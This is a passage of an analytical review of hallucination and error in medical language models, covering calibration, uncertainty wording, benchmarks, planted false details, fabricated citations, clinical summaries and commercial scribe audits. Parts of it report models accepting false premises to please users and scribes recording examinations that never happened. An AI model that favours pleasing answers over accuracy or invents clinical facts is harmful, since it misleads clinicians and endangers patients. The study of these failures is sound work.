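| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.5% | 1.08 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 93.8% | 1.18 |
| Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B | 90.1% | 1.40 |

Llama-3.1-70B missed the target because its sets were too small, almost always containing a single answer. OpenBioLLM, a model further trained on medical text, met the target but needed larger sets than DeepSeek-R1-70B.

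The 90% is an average over all questions, so the sets can be much less reliable for some groups of patients. Sets that contain the right answer for 99% of one half of patients and 81% of the other half still average 90%. *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death* found this kind of imbalance when a GPT model used notes from the first 24 hours of intensive care to predict which patients would die. The sets exceeded the 90% target overall but fell below it for patients who survived.

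The guarantee can also fail when a hospital's patients differ from those in the calibration set. In *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, a pancreatic tumour classifier that was not a language model had a target of 95% but reached at most about 85% on a different group of patients. A hospital would therefore need calibration questions from its own patients, and would have to replace them as its patients or the model changed.

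Conformal prediction suits tasks with a fixed list of possible answers and a person to choose among them. *ICD coding of death certificates with generative language models* uses it to give human coders a short list of codes for the cause of death. Conformal prediction is harder to apply to a clinical note, because there is no list of every statement a model might make.

### Voicing doubt instead of abstaining

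Yona and colleagues would rather have models give uncertain answers and say how uncertain they are, which they call faithful uncertainty. They measure it by comparing how certain an answer sounds with how consistently the model gives that answer, whether or not it is true. If four of ten repeated replies contradict "amoxicillin", the model's internal confidence in it is 0.6. If readers would take the flat statement "Give amoxicillin" as certain, the gap is 0.4 and the answer scores 0.6 for faithfulness. "Probably amoxicillin, but I'm not sure" would score 1 if readers took it to mean a 60% chance.

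Current models are bad at matching their wording to their confidence. On a score of this match that gives each level of confidence equal weight, leading models typically get between 0.5 and 0.7, where 0.5 means that wording has no relation to confidence. Yona and colleagues argue that this should be easier to fix than hallucination itself, because a model's wording only has to reflect how consistent its answers are, not whether they are true.

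Some evidence suggests that training helps models recognise uncertainty. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, the best model without special training recognised diagnostic uncertainty with 5.7% accuracy, while fine-tuned models reached between 59% and 66%. But Yona and colleagues point out that the right amount of doubt depends on what a model knows, which changes as developers train it. A fixed set of training examples might teach a model to doubt things it now knows, or to hedge whenever a question mentions something rare.

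Another objection is that users prefer decisive answers. Yona and colleagues reply that a model can express uncertainty about only a particular date or claim, and that their proposal does not apply to creative writing. Boie and colleagues cite research in which expressing uncertainty made people less likely to rely too heavily on a model's answers, so answers that users like less may still be safer.

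A developer who used Yona and colleagues' narrower definition of hallucination could report fewer hallucinations after adding warnings, even if the model gave just as many wrong answers as before. For medical use, reporting both the total number of wrong answers and the number given without a warning would be safer.

In the example of 1,000 questions, a model with an AUROC of 0.71 that voiced doubt instead of abstaining would give 390 more right answers, but also 200 more wrong ones. A doctor would have to check all 590 to know which were right. The 50 wrong answers above the cutoff would still come without a warning, and Yona and colleagues accept that only improving a model's knowledge can remove its confident errors. Voicing doubt is most useful when checking is quick, as with a drug dose in a formulary. When a doctor has no time to check, a hedged wrong answer can still do harm, and it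 may be better for the model to abstain.

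## Tests of medical question answering

Most of the calibration experiments used exam questions with a fixed list of options. These questions measure how often a model picks the wrong answer, but not whether it invents a reference, explains a disease that doesn't exist or fails to recommend an urgent blood test. Researchers have designed other tests for those errors. The reported error rates range from about 2% to more than 80%, largely because the tests count different things and their questions vary widely in difficulty.

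### Missing knowledge and faulty reasoning

*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* reports tests of 11 models, seven general and four specialised in medicine. The tests use seven tasks from Med-HALT, a 2023 benchmark for medical hallucination. Three tasks test reasoning by asking the model to judge a randomly suggested answer, recognise that none of the options is right, or identify a nonsense question. The other four test memory of the medical literature. In one, the model has to give an article's title from its number in PubMed, the main index of medical research.

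The general models did much better, with a median share of responses without a hallucination of 76.6%, against 51.3% for the medical models. The paper's test statistic implies that the general model scored higher than the medical one in 27 of the 28 possible pairings. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, scored between 28.6% and 61.9%.

This doesn't show that medical training makes a model worse. Two of the medical models tested have only 13 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading general models. A fairer test would compare the same model before and after medical training.

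Asking the models to reason step by step reduced hallucinations significantly in 86.4% of the comparisons. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it raised accuracy from 87.6% to over 97%, which removed more than three quarters of the errors. An instruction such as "Let's think step by step" contains no medical facts, so the model must already have had most of the knowledge it needed for those questions. Physicians who audited the remaining hallucinations traced 64–72% of them to mistakes about cause or timing rather than gaps in knowledge.

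These results are evidence against explaining medical hallucinations by missing facts. Kalai and Vempala's lower bound concerns facts that a model can neither recall nor infer. Gaps in knowledge of every kind account for at most 36% of the remaining errors, according to the physicians' figures. The bound doesn't apply to many of those gaps, because they probably concern facts that plenty of texts repeat. The 2025 inequality from Kalai and colleagues does cover faulty reasoning, but it links such errors to a weakness of the model, which developers can reduce.

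The exact percentages deserve less weight than the general pattern, because a physician who reads an answer can't see how the model arrived at it. If a model attributes a symptom to the wrong drug, it may have mixed up the dates or lacked information about the drug's side effects.

The share of reasoning errors also depends on the task. In another part of the project, seven annotators with medical training checked five models' answers about 20 published case records. The models had to put events in order, interpret laboratory results and suggest diagnoses. Each record supplied the facts about the patient, so missing knowledge was less likely to cause errors than in a question about a drug dose. Hallucination rates reached 24.6% for the order of events, 18.7% for laboratory results and 22% for diagnosis. The annotators also found omissions, such as a timeline that left out a patient's use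 of oxycodone and cocaine.

HLTH (2026), a health-industry site, describes a question on which medical knowledge can lead a model to the wrong answer. A patient has a cough and takes enalapril, a blood-pressure drug that, like ramipril, is well known for causing coughs, but this cough began before the first pill. Of 13 models tested in March 2026, Gemini was consistently right, Grok was right only when it reasoned for long enough, and the other 11 failed every time. A model that knew nothing about enalapril would have been less likely to blame the drug. This is only one question, so it provides little evidence of how common such errors are.

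### Advice that could cause severe harm

A doctor who asks for advice usually wants a plan, and a plan can be dangerous even if every statement in it is true. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) introduces a benchmark to measure this danger. Its cases come from 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient and the specialist replies after reading the record. Physicians picked 149 candidates and changed details so that nobody could identify the patients. Specialists then approved ten cases in each of ten specialties.

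To decide what a good plan contains, the researchers had eight models propose appropriate and inappropriate actions for every case. They merged duplicates, leaving 4,249 actions, and three doctors from a panel of 29, mostly specialists, rated each action from 1 to 9. A 9 meant that leaving the action out could cause severe harm, and a 1 meant that taking it could cause severe harm. An error counted as severe only if all three doctors rated it as severe.

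In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had reacted badly to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised withholding the next dose for now and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving the infusion more slowly, after other drugs to dampen the reaction. Wu and colleagues cite Gemini's answer as an example of a weaker response.

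The 2026 revision of the paper covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up references. They made severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) names GPT-5.5 as the best of the general models, at 8.9%, and Llama 4 Maverick as the worst.

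More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. An omission here is a failure to recommend something the patient needed, such as a test, whereas an omission in a clinical note is a failure to include information from the source. Neither is a hallucination. Harmful recommendations need not involve hallucination either. The advice to continue nivolumab, for example, was a bad judgment about facts the model had right. NOHARM is therefore good evidence about the safety of medical advice but weak evidence about hallucination.

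Wu and colleagues also used the benchmark to score an imaginary adviser that never recommends anything. This adviser never hallucinates, but it had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model they tested. A model that abstains too readily could therefore do more harm than one that sometimes makes mistakes, at least in cases like these, where the patient needs something done.

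An automated grader matched each model's plan to the list of rated actions. It agreed with physicians slightly better than they agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.80 against 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). But Wu and colleagues found the grader very strict. It often recorded an omission when a plan implied an action without stating it, and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. Some of the 80% therefore reflects how much a model writes down. The requirement that all three doctors agree, however, lowers the number of severe errors.

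Klaus and MacCarthy overstate the result for GPT-5.5 when they describe it as potential severe harm in almost one in ten of its health responses. The cases were puzzling enough that a doctor had asked a specialist for help, and most health questions are easier. Wu and colleagues warn against reading their rates as the frequency of harm in real care. The rates are more useful for comparing models and for showing how easily irrelevant details affect their answers. Every model did worse when physicians changed details that shouldn't alter the advice.

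The same paper reports a randomised study of 101 generalist doctors, who each wrote plans for six of the cases. They worked without AI on two cases, could chat with GPT-5.4 on two and could use any resource they liked on two. Access to AI improved their plans, but the plans still scored below those of leading models working alone. When the doctors used AI, they exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages per case. They often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had made, so a doctor's review can evidently add omissions as well as remove errors.

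### False details planted in the prompt

Two studies from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, in New York, examined errors that start with the user rather than the model.

In the earlier study, *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (2025), Omar, Sorin and colleagues wrote 300 short patient stories, each containing one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. They gave the stories to six models and counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail. They then repeated the test with a one-line warning that some of the information might be inaccurate.

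| | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average of six models | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o, the best of the six | 53% | 23% |

Without the warning, rates reached 82%. The warning cut the average rate by a third and GPT-4o's by more than half, although Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* quotes a senior author as saying that it cut errors "nearly in half". Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most probable words, gave no significant improvement. This suggests that the elaborations were the models' most probable responses and not a result of random sampling.

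Repeating a planted error is different from inventing one. Suppose a referral letter says that a patient has Venmore's disease, which doesn't exist. A summary that lists the disease is faithful to the letter, but if the model adds that the disease is inherited and responds to steroids, it has produced an open-domain hallucination triggered by the letter. Omar and colleagues counted this second kind of error.

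Kalai and Vempala's theorem doesn't predict either error, because it covers only models used without a prompt. The effect of the warning also counts against an explanation based on missing facts, since the warning prevented a third of the errors without identifying the false detail. In those cases, the model could apparently have treated the strange term as suspect without the warning.

Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts* describes a likely reason. Researchers there asked five models simple questions about drug safety and concluded that general-purpose models tend to favor helpfulness over critical thinking. A user who asks how to treat Venmore's disease seems to want a treatment, and training that rewards satisfying answers would make the model more likely to supply one.

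The warning may also make models question true details, but Omar and colleagues could not measure this because all 300 stories contained a false detail. A model that called every story suspicious would have scored perfectly. In a clinic nearly all the details are true, and a model that kept questioning them would soon annoy its users. A better test would include stories with no false details and count how often the model called them suspicious.

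The later study was much larger. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, it put more than a million prompts to nine models, using three kinds of material:

- discharge summaries from a database of real hospital records, each with one fabricated recommendation added
- health myths that people had posted on Reddit
- 300 short clinical scenarios that physicians had written and checked

The researchers presented each item in several wordings, from neutral to emotional or leading. In one discharge note, they included advice that patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus drink cold milk, and several models accepted this as ordinary guidance. The announcement gives no rates, with or without a warning, so it can't show whether the nine models did better than the six in the earlier study. Its main conclusion is that models are more likely to accept a false claim if it is written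 in the confident style of a clinical document.

This matters for summaries as well as answers. If a model silently deletes the advice about milk, the summary no longer reflects the note, and nobody learns that the note is wrong. If the model repeats the advice without comment, it passes the mistake on to the patient. The best response is to repeat the advice and flag it, but a test that records only whether the model accepted or rejected the claim doesn't measure whether the model did both.

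### Fabricated references

References are among the easiest statements to check, because reviewers can look them up in an index. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) audited orthodontic advice by putting 100 questions to five models and checking the citations in their answers against PubMed and CrossRef, a registry of published research. Forty-five of the questions named something that doesn't exist, so any substantial explanation of it had to be invented. Reviewers have much less room to disagree about these checks than about whether advice is sound.

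Allaf and Ozcan object to counting all hallucinations equally. A clinician who follows an invented treatment protocol may injure a patient, while one who looks up an invented article loses a few minutes. They therefore sorted hallucinations into clinical, operational and epistemic tiers to see whether models that produce more of them are also more dangerous.

The proportion of trap questions in such a benchmark also greatly affects the overall hallucination rate. Suppose a model hallucinates on 60% of trap questions, which ask about nonexistent things, and on 10% of ordinary ones. Its overall rate would be 32.5% on a test with 45 traps in 100 questions and 10.5% on a test with one trap in 100.

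The four memory tasks in Med-HALT measure something similar by asking for the link or title of a real article. Nobody can infer a PubMed number from an article's contents, so Kalai and Vempala's bound could apply to the numbers of obscure articles, but not widely cited ones. In practice, there is little reason to have a model recall these numbers, because PubMed supplies them.

A real reference may still fail to support the sentence it follows. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* describes an earlier test for this problem, in which even the most advanced models of the time fell far short of substantiating their answers. One answer failed to distinguish between types of defibrillator, although the newer type uses a lower current. Models that searched for sources before answering did better but still made such errors. Somebody has to read the cited article to find these errors, because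 they can't be found by checking an index.

### Scores for newer models

Most of the models in these studies are now old. Developers publish health scores for newer ones, but mainly on tests that don't isolate hallucination. One of them is HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations from OpenAI. A separate version, HealthBench Professional, covers clinicians' uses. Physicians write the criteria, which cover accuracy, safety, completeness and communication. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives these results for HealthBench Professional, on a scale with a maximum of 100:

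| Model | Adjusted score | Unadjusted score | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.8 | 57.2 | 3,818 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 | 64.1 | 3,228 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.7 | 68.2 | 3,185 |

The length adjustment is necessary because a longer answer has more chances to meet the criteria. It subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, so GPT-6 Astra lost about 3.5 points.

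Progress has been quick. In May 2026, Wizwand's *Clinical Reasoning on HealthBench Professional (525 cases)* listed GPT-5.4 at 48.1, Claude Opus 4.7 at 47 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 43.8. Comparing scores between companies is risky, however, because OpenAI's are not comparable with those in Anthropic's system cards, according to LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmark results.

A model can lose points for failing to ask a question or mention a follow-up appointment, and it can gain enough points elsewhere to make up for a wrong dose. A score of 64.7 therefore does not mean that 35.3% of the answers contain a falsehood.

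OpenAI's system card has a separate test for hallucination. It reuses ChatGPT conversations on any subject in which users had reported a factual error, and records whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the reported one. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use because it chose conversations in which earlier models had failed. This selection also favours any new model to some extent, because the questions were chosen for its predecessors' failures.

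Wizwand's *Hallucination Suppression on HealthBench Hallu*, a leaderboard from February 2026, comes closer to giving a hallucination rate for health answers. It lists a "refuted" rate of 2.37% for GPT-5.2, with another 2.78% uncertain. Baichuan-M3, a medical model, had a refuted rate of 4.68% without a form of reinforcement learning that accounts for factual accuracy, and 2.45% with it. This fits the evidence from Mohamadi and colleagues that what developers reward in training affects how often a model states falsehoods.

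A hospital could make opposite decisions about the same model depending on whether the 2.37% error rate is measured per claim or per answer. If 2.37% of individual claims are false, and an answer makes 20 claims whose errors are independent, about 38% of answers would contain at least one false claim. If the rate is per answer, the model is far more reliable.

### What benchmarks miss about patients' questions

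A benchmark usually gives the model a complete and orderly case. Wu and colleagues, for example, added clarifying details to their cases so that graders could interpret them. A patient may leave out the one fact that matters, such as a pregnancy, and the model then has to ask about it. A patient may also include a wrong diagnosis from a previous search, which resembles the false details that Omar and colleagues planted. Patients are less able than doctors to recognise a bad answer.

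Fewer tests use patients' own questions. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites research showing that standard benchmarks contain too few of them. It also cites a physician-led evaluation that found 5–13% of chatbots' answers to real patients unsafe. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) describes a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek in which a fifth of the answers were "highly problematic". Stanford HAI also found that errors were more likely on questions from lay people. "Unsafe" and "highly problematic" are different standards, so the figures can't be used to rank the chatbots. They do suggest that a high exam score is a poor guide to how well a model answers the public's questions.

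OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports more favorable results. Physicians wrote replies to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other physicians rated replies from GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's free model at the time, above the physicians' replies. They found that the model missed fewer warning signs and asked for missing context more often. The comparison covered 3,500 responses, but OpenAI was testing its own product. The comparison was also limited to written replies, while a doctor who sees a patient can examine them and order tests.

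The choice of grader can also change the results. *No-Harm-Jury* cites a study in which different language models, acting as judges, showed essentially no agreement on absolute scores (an alpha of about 0.04, where 1 is perfect agreement). In NOHARM, by contrast, agreement was good, likely because the grader only had to decide whether a plan contained a particular action, which is probably much easier than scoring a whole answer. A harm rate that depends on one model's overall impression of each answer therefore calls for caution.

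Researchers mostly test models through a developer's programming interface, while patients use apps. When Wu and colleagues typed cases into clinical products by hand, the products scored lower in every available comparison than the same systems had through the interface. The tests took place at slightly different times, which may explain part of the gap. Companies also keep changing their models, which is why one of the Mount Sinai researchers argues in ConsultantLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI* that testing has to continue after release.

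OpenAI monitors real use and reports that the share of health responses with at least one flagged factual problem fell by 71% over two months in 2026, but it doesn't give the share itself. The share could have fallen from 10% to 2.9%, or from 1% to 0.29%. Even at 0.29%, a billion health responses would include 2.9 million with a flagged problem, plus any errors that the automated monitors missed. Only research on patients can show how many of those errors changed what a patient did.

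## Clinical summaries checked by clinicians

Clinicians can check a summary against the patient's record, so researchers can count its errors more directly than errors in an answer from memory. Kalai and Vempala's theorem sets no minimum for these errors. Yet published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 checklist for reporting such studies. The lowest figure is the share of sentences that contained hallucinations. Another study, which used the same June 2023 generation of GPT-4 as the study behind that figure, counted whole summaries and found hallucinations in 42% of them.

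### Notes from mock consultations

The 1.47% comes from Asgari and colleagues, who had GPT-4 draft notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations. They ran 18 experiments of 25 notes each, changing the prompt or the workflow between experiments. Fifty doctors checked the notes, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of the 12,999 note sentences. They also found that 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) should have been in the notes but were left out. They graded 44% of the hallucinations and 17% of the omissions as major. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm. That may be true of a single error, but there were more major omissions (286) than major hallucinations (84).

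Of the hallucinations, 43% were fabricated and 30% were negations, in which the note contradicted something from the consultation. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, the part of the note that lists the next steps for colleagues and patients.

The table shows how the error counts changed with the instructions in four of the experiments.

| Experiment | Major hallucinations in 25 notes | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
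|---|---|---|---|
| 3: prompt with a template | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| 8: revised template and detailed style rules | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| 5: model lists the facts first, then writes the note | 25 | 47 | 188 |
| 11: fixed data format, after several revisions | 2 | 0 | 54 |

Having the model list the facts before writing the note made every kind of error more common. One possible reason is that the model then works from the list as well as the transcript, so a mistake in the list can carry over into the note.

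The improvement in omissions is more convincing than the improvement in hallucinations. If five major hallucinations were divided at random between two sets of notes, the split would be at least as uneven as four to one 37.5% of the time. The researchers also used the same transcripts to revise their prompts and to compare them, so the best prompts may do somewhat worse on new consultations.

Asgari and colleagues all worked for Tortus AI, and the baseline prompts came from the company's product. Its senior clinicians also made the final decision on what counted as an error. The claim that the best prompts beat human note-takers therefore calls for some caution. It relies on an earlier study's average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. When Asgari and colleagues had clinicians write notes from transcripts, those notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's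 but fewer omissions.

### Emergency department summaries

Williams and colleagues had emergency medicine residents check summaries of 100 real visits to a San Francisco emergency department. Only a third of GPT-4's summaries and a tenth of GPT-3.5-turbo's had no errors.

| Summaries with at least one | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 42% | 64% |
| Omission | 47% | 50% |
| Inaccuracy | 10% | 36% |

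The researchers list 48 separate hallucinations by GPT-4. In 15 of them, GPT-4 filled gaps that the hospital had created by removing identifying details from the notes. A hospital that summarises its own unredacted records wouldn't have this problem. Without those 15, at most 33 of the 100 summaries could have contained a hallucination.

Many of the others were follow-up appointments or advice about when to return. The advice was often appropriate for the diagnosis, but the doctor's note didn't mention it. This is less alarming than an invented symptom, but a patient could still wait for an appointment that nobody has booked.

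An attending physician scored each GPT-4 error for potential harm from 0 to 7, and the average was 0.57. Hallucinations averaged 0.42 and omissions 0.67. But the worst error was a hallucination, in which GPT-4 filled a redacted gap with vertigo "likely due to a stroke" when the patient had a migraine. Two omissions could also have caused permanent harm, and one left out that staff had activated the hospital's stroke protocol.

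The low average is consistent with Asgari and colleagues' finding that 44% of hallucinations were major. They counted an error as major if it could change diagnosis or management. An invented neurology appointment could meet that definition and still score only 1 for harm, the score for inconvenience or mild distress.

### From sentences to notes

If every sentence has a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, independently of the others, the chance that a note of n sentences contains at least one is

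1 − (1 − 0.0147)ⁿ

A 20-sentence note would have about a 26% chance of containing something unsupported. The notes in Asgari and colleagues' study averaged 28.9 sentences, which raises the chance to about 35%. Even with a low error rate per sentence, a doctor would find something unsupported in about one note in three.

The errors are probably not independent, because errors tend to cluster. The experiment in which GPT-4 listed the facts first produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations in only 25 notes. At most 162 of the 450 notes (36%) could therefore contain a hallucination, counting all 25 of those notes and one more for each of the other 137 hallucinations. Applying the formula separately to that experiment and to the other 17 lowers the estimate from 35% to about 31%. Errors probably cluster within notes too. A model that misidentifies the drug a patient stopped may repeat the mistake in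 the history, the assessment and the plan, which would lower the share of affected notes further.

Counting errors per document avoids the need to assume independence, and it brings the two studies much closer together.

| | Asgari and colleagues | Williams and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 450 | 100 |
| Hallucinations | 191 | 48 |
| Hallucinations per document | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Omissions | 1,712 | 64 |
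| Omissions per document | 3.8 | 0.64 |

The hallucination rates per document are nearly the same, but the emergency summaries were shorter. If their typical 235 words make about 15 sentences, the 48 hallucinations come to roughly 3% of sentences, about twice Asgari and colleagues' rate. The difference looks almost thirtyfold when their 1.47% of sentences is compared with the 42% of emergency summaries that contained a hallucination. The redacted gaps account for some of the remaining twofold difference, and the two teams also defined hallucinations differently.

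Comparing the omission percentages is misleading. Asgari and colleagues' 3.45% is far lower than 47%, but they counted six times as many omissions per document. Their reviewers marked every missing transcript sentence, so one omitted topic could count several times.

### Stroke reports

In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, Eminovic, Lindholz and colleagues (2025) trained seven small models to turn a report's detailed findings into the short impression that ends it. They used 1,900 German reports of mechanical thrombectomy, a procedure in which doctors remove a clot from a brain artery after a stroke. A radiology resident then checked 100 summaries from each of the four best models, and a senior neuroradiologist helped with discrepancies.

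For each model, 23% to 25% of the summaries contained a hallucination. Of these errors, 45% were about which side the reopened vessel was on, and 31% were about which vessel it was. Both are serious mistakes in a stroke patient's record.

The hallucination rate also leaves out many errors. When a summary named the reopened vessel, its description of the vessel was not fully correct 36–41% of the time. Fifty-three of the reports contained other important information, such as a complication, and the models reported it completely and correctly in only four to ten of them. In one case the procedure had caused a bleed, but the summaries said there were no complications.

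The design of the task may have encouraged some guessing. The researchers prompted the models to pay particular attention to a score for how well blood flow had returned, but 17 of the 100 findings sections didn't include that score. Radiologists also write their impressions after seeing the images, so the training examples may have taught the models to add facts that the findings don't contain. The models had at most nine billion parameters, and the researchers had compressed them to save memory, so the results are weak evidence about larger ones. No one checked the radiologists' own impressions for errors, so the study has no human baseline.

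### Comparisons with doctors' own writing

Doctors make mistakes in summaries too, and several studies have measured both their errors and those of language models. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025), seven GPs wrote 70 simulated patient records, each covering ten contacts with a practice. GPT-4 and a GP who hadn't written the record each summarised it in about 100 words, and three other GPs rated both summaries.

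The raters scored the GPs' summaries 7.39 out of 10 on average and GPT-4's summaries 7.00. They noted 12 inaccuracies in the GPs' summaries and 11 in GPT-4's. GPT-4 left out less of the important information but included much more that was superfluous. The raters called only one error a hallucination. GPT-4 had written that a patient's dose of a diabetes drug went up because the disease was getting worse, but the patient had tolerated the starting dose and was due an increase.

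These counts are probably too low, because they come from the raters' comments and not from a check of every sentence. The raters correctly guessed in about 90% of cases whether a person or GPT-4 had written a summary, so they may have been more likely to call an error a hallucination when they thought GPT-4 had made it. The GPs typically took seven minutes just to read a record, most of a standard ten-minute appointment, so their summaries may be better than the ones they could write in a working clinic.

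*Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (2026) compared newer models with physicians on ward-round records for patients with acute poisoning.

| Average errors per record | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrications | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Omissions | 1.45 | 1.62 | 0.68 |

The models invented things about as often as the physicians did, but they left out more than twice as much. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (2026) reports a similar pattern at a Dutch hospital, where clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries without knowing who had written them. The model's summaries were about as correct as the physicians' but less complete. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the model's.

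Other comparisons had conflicting results on accuracy. In the 2023 preprint *Clinical Text Summarization*, models adapted to the task hallucinated less often than medical experts. But when the San Francisco group later tested summaries of 100 hospital stays in *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), the model's summaries had more errors than the physicians', according to a synopsis by Practical Reviews. Doctors' summaries are therefore an imperfect standard, and models seem to fall short of it more consistently by leaving information out than by making it up.

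### Results from 2026

Recent studies of hospital summaries report far fewer hallucinations than the 42% for GPT-4. Stanford physicians who gave feedback on 100 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro reported hallucinations in 2%, inaccuracies in 20% and omissions in 25%, according to TechTarget. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites another evaluation, in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions but only five hallucinations in 147 AI-written chart summaries.

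Better models probably explain part of the drop. But the San Francisco reviewers searched each section of a summary for errors, while the Stanford physicians gave their feedback during ordinary work and may have missed more.

The largest of the new benchmarks used mainly software to check its summaries. In *Faithful by Design*, Robert Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarise 200 registered clinical trials separately for doctors, patients and insurers, for a total of 1,800 summaries. Williams instructed the models to use only information in the trial's record, and a program then estimated whether each sentence followed from that record.

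One annotator also checked 51 of the outputs, scoring each from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The average for unsupported claims was 1.55. Only scores of 1 can pull the average below 2, so at least 23 of the 51 outputs must have received the lowest score. Some of the unsupported claims may have been true, such as an explanation of how a drug works that isn't in the trial's record. The program's scores had almost no correlation with the annotator's on this point (−0.06), so we can't use the 1,800 automated scores to estimate how common such claims are.

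Omissions are even easier to miss, because a reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. Lin and colleagues, also at Stanford, had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarise 25 hospital stays. A program then picked out ten sentences from each patient's notes that doctors would usually include but the summary did not cover. Two clinicians reviewed these suggestions, and at least one of them confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary. Some of these may be matters of taste, and it is easier to accept a suggested omission than to think of one. But the Stanford physicians who reviewed the same model's summaries without such suggestions reported omissions in only a quarter of them.

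## Audits of commercial AI scribes and why their error rates disagree

NHS England requires organisations that adopt an AI scribe to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions, but it sets no standard for measuring that rate, as Fox, Markham and colleagues point out in *One note in three* (2026). They audited three commercial scribes and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the notes. When they reviewed a sample of those notes using other methods, the share with a failure ranged from 28% to 97%.

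The researchers work at Composo, a company that builds tools for evaluating AI, so they have an interest in persuading hospitals to evaluate scribes. But they did not test a product of their own, and they have published their instructions and software for others to use. They identify the three products only as Scribes A, B and C.

### How the audit worked

In 57 of the 142 consultations, British clinicians saw actors. Another 45 were simulated American outpatient visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40, so none involved a real patient. Scribe A worked from transcripts and wrote two notes per consultation in different formats. Scribes B and C listened to audio and wrote one each. The researchers checked the resulting 565 notes in four steps.

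1. Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times. Eleven searches each looked for one kind of error, such as a wrong dose, and the last looked for anything else. Together they proposed 13,678 candidate errors.

2. The same model rated the importance of each candidate. Dropping the least important left 5,898.

3. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each received the full note and transcript, with an instruction to refute the candidate if they could defensibly do so. Both upheld 423 candidates, both rejected 4,663, and they disagreed about 812.

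4. GPT-5.4 decided the 812 disagreements and upheld 195 candidates, for a total of 618 verified findings.

Several searches could find the same error, so the researchers estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors. A cruder grouping gives 352 to 529. Double counting doesn't affect the main result, that 177 of the 565 notes had at least one finding.

The 31.3% includes more than hallucinations. About 63% of the findings were additions or wrong statements, most of which would count as closed-domain hallucinations. Another 23% were omissions, and the rest were misplaced text or findings that the researchers' software could not classify.

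The rate also depends on the mix of consultations. It was 43.4% for the British recordings but under 20% for the consultations the researchers wrote. The rate ranged from 21.3% for Scribe A to 42.3% for Scribe C, but Fox and colleagues advise against ranking the products, partly because Scribe A received transcripts while the others had to transcribe audio.

### What the scribes got wrong

In ten telephone consultations, Scribes B and C recorded physical examinations that could not have taken place. In one, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient but couldn't. Scribe C's note still had a physical examination section describing the patient's rash. Anyone reading that note would think a clinician had seen the rash. The researchers don't know how many of the other consultations took place by telephone, so they can't say how often this happens.

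In another consultation, the clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that keeps the thumb still, and immediately corrected this to a wrist brace. Two of the scribes recorded the splint as treatment given, one with the words "Thumb spica applied". A checker that only searched the transcript for "thumb spica" would find it and approve the note. To catch the error, a checker has to recognise the clinician's correction. All the findings of this kind came from this one consultation, so they show that the error can occur but not how common it is.

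The largest group of findings concerned allergies and medicines. A clinician prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note recorded half that dose. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an allergy to aspirin. A doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

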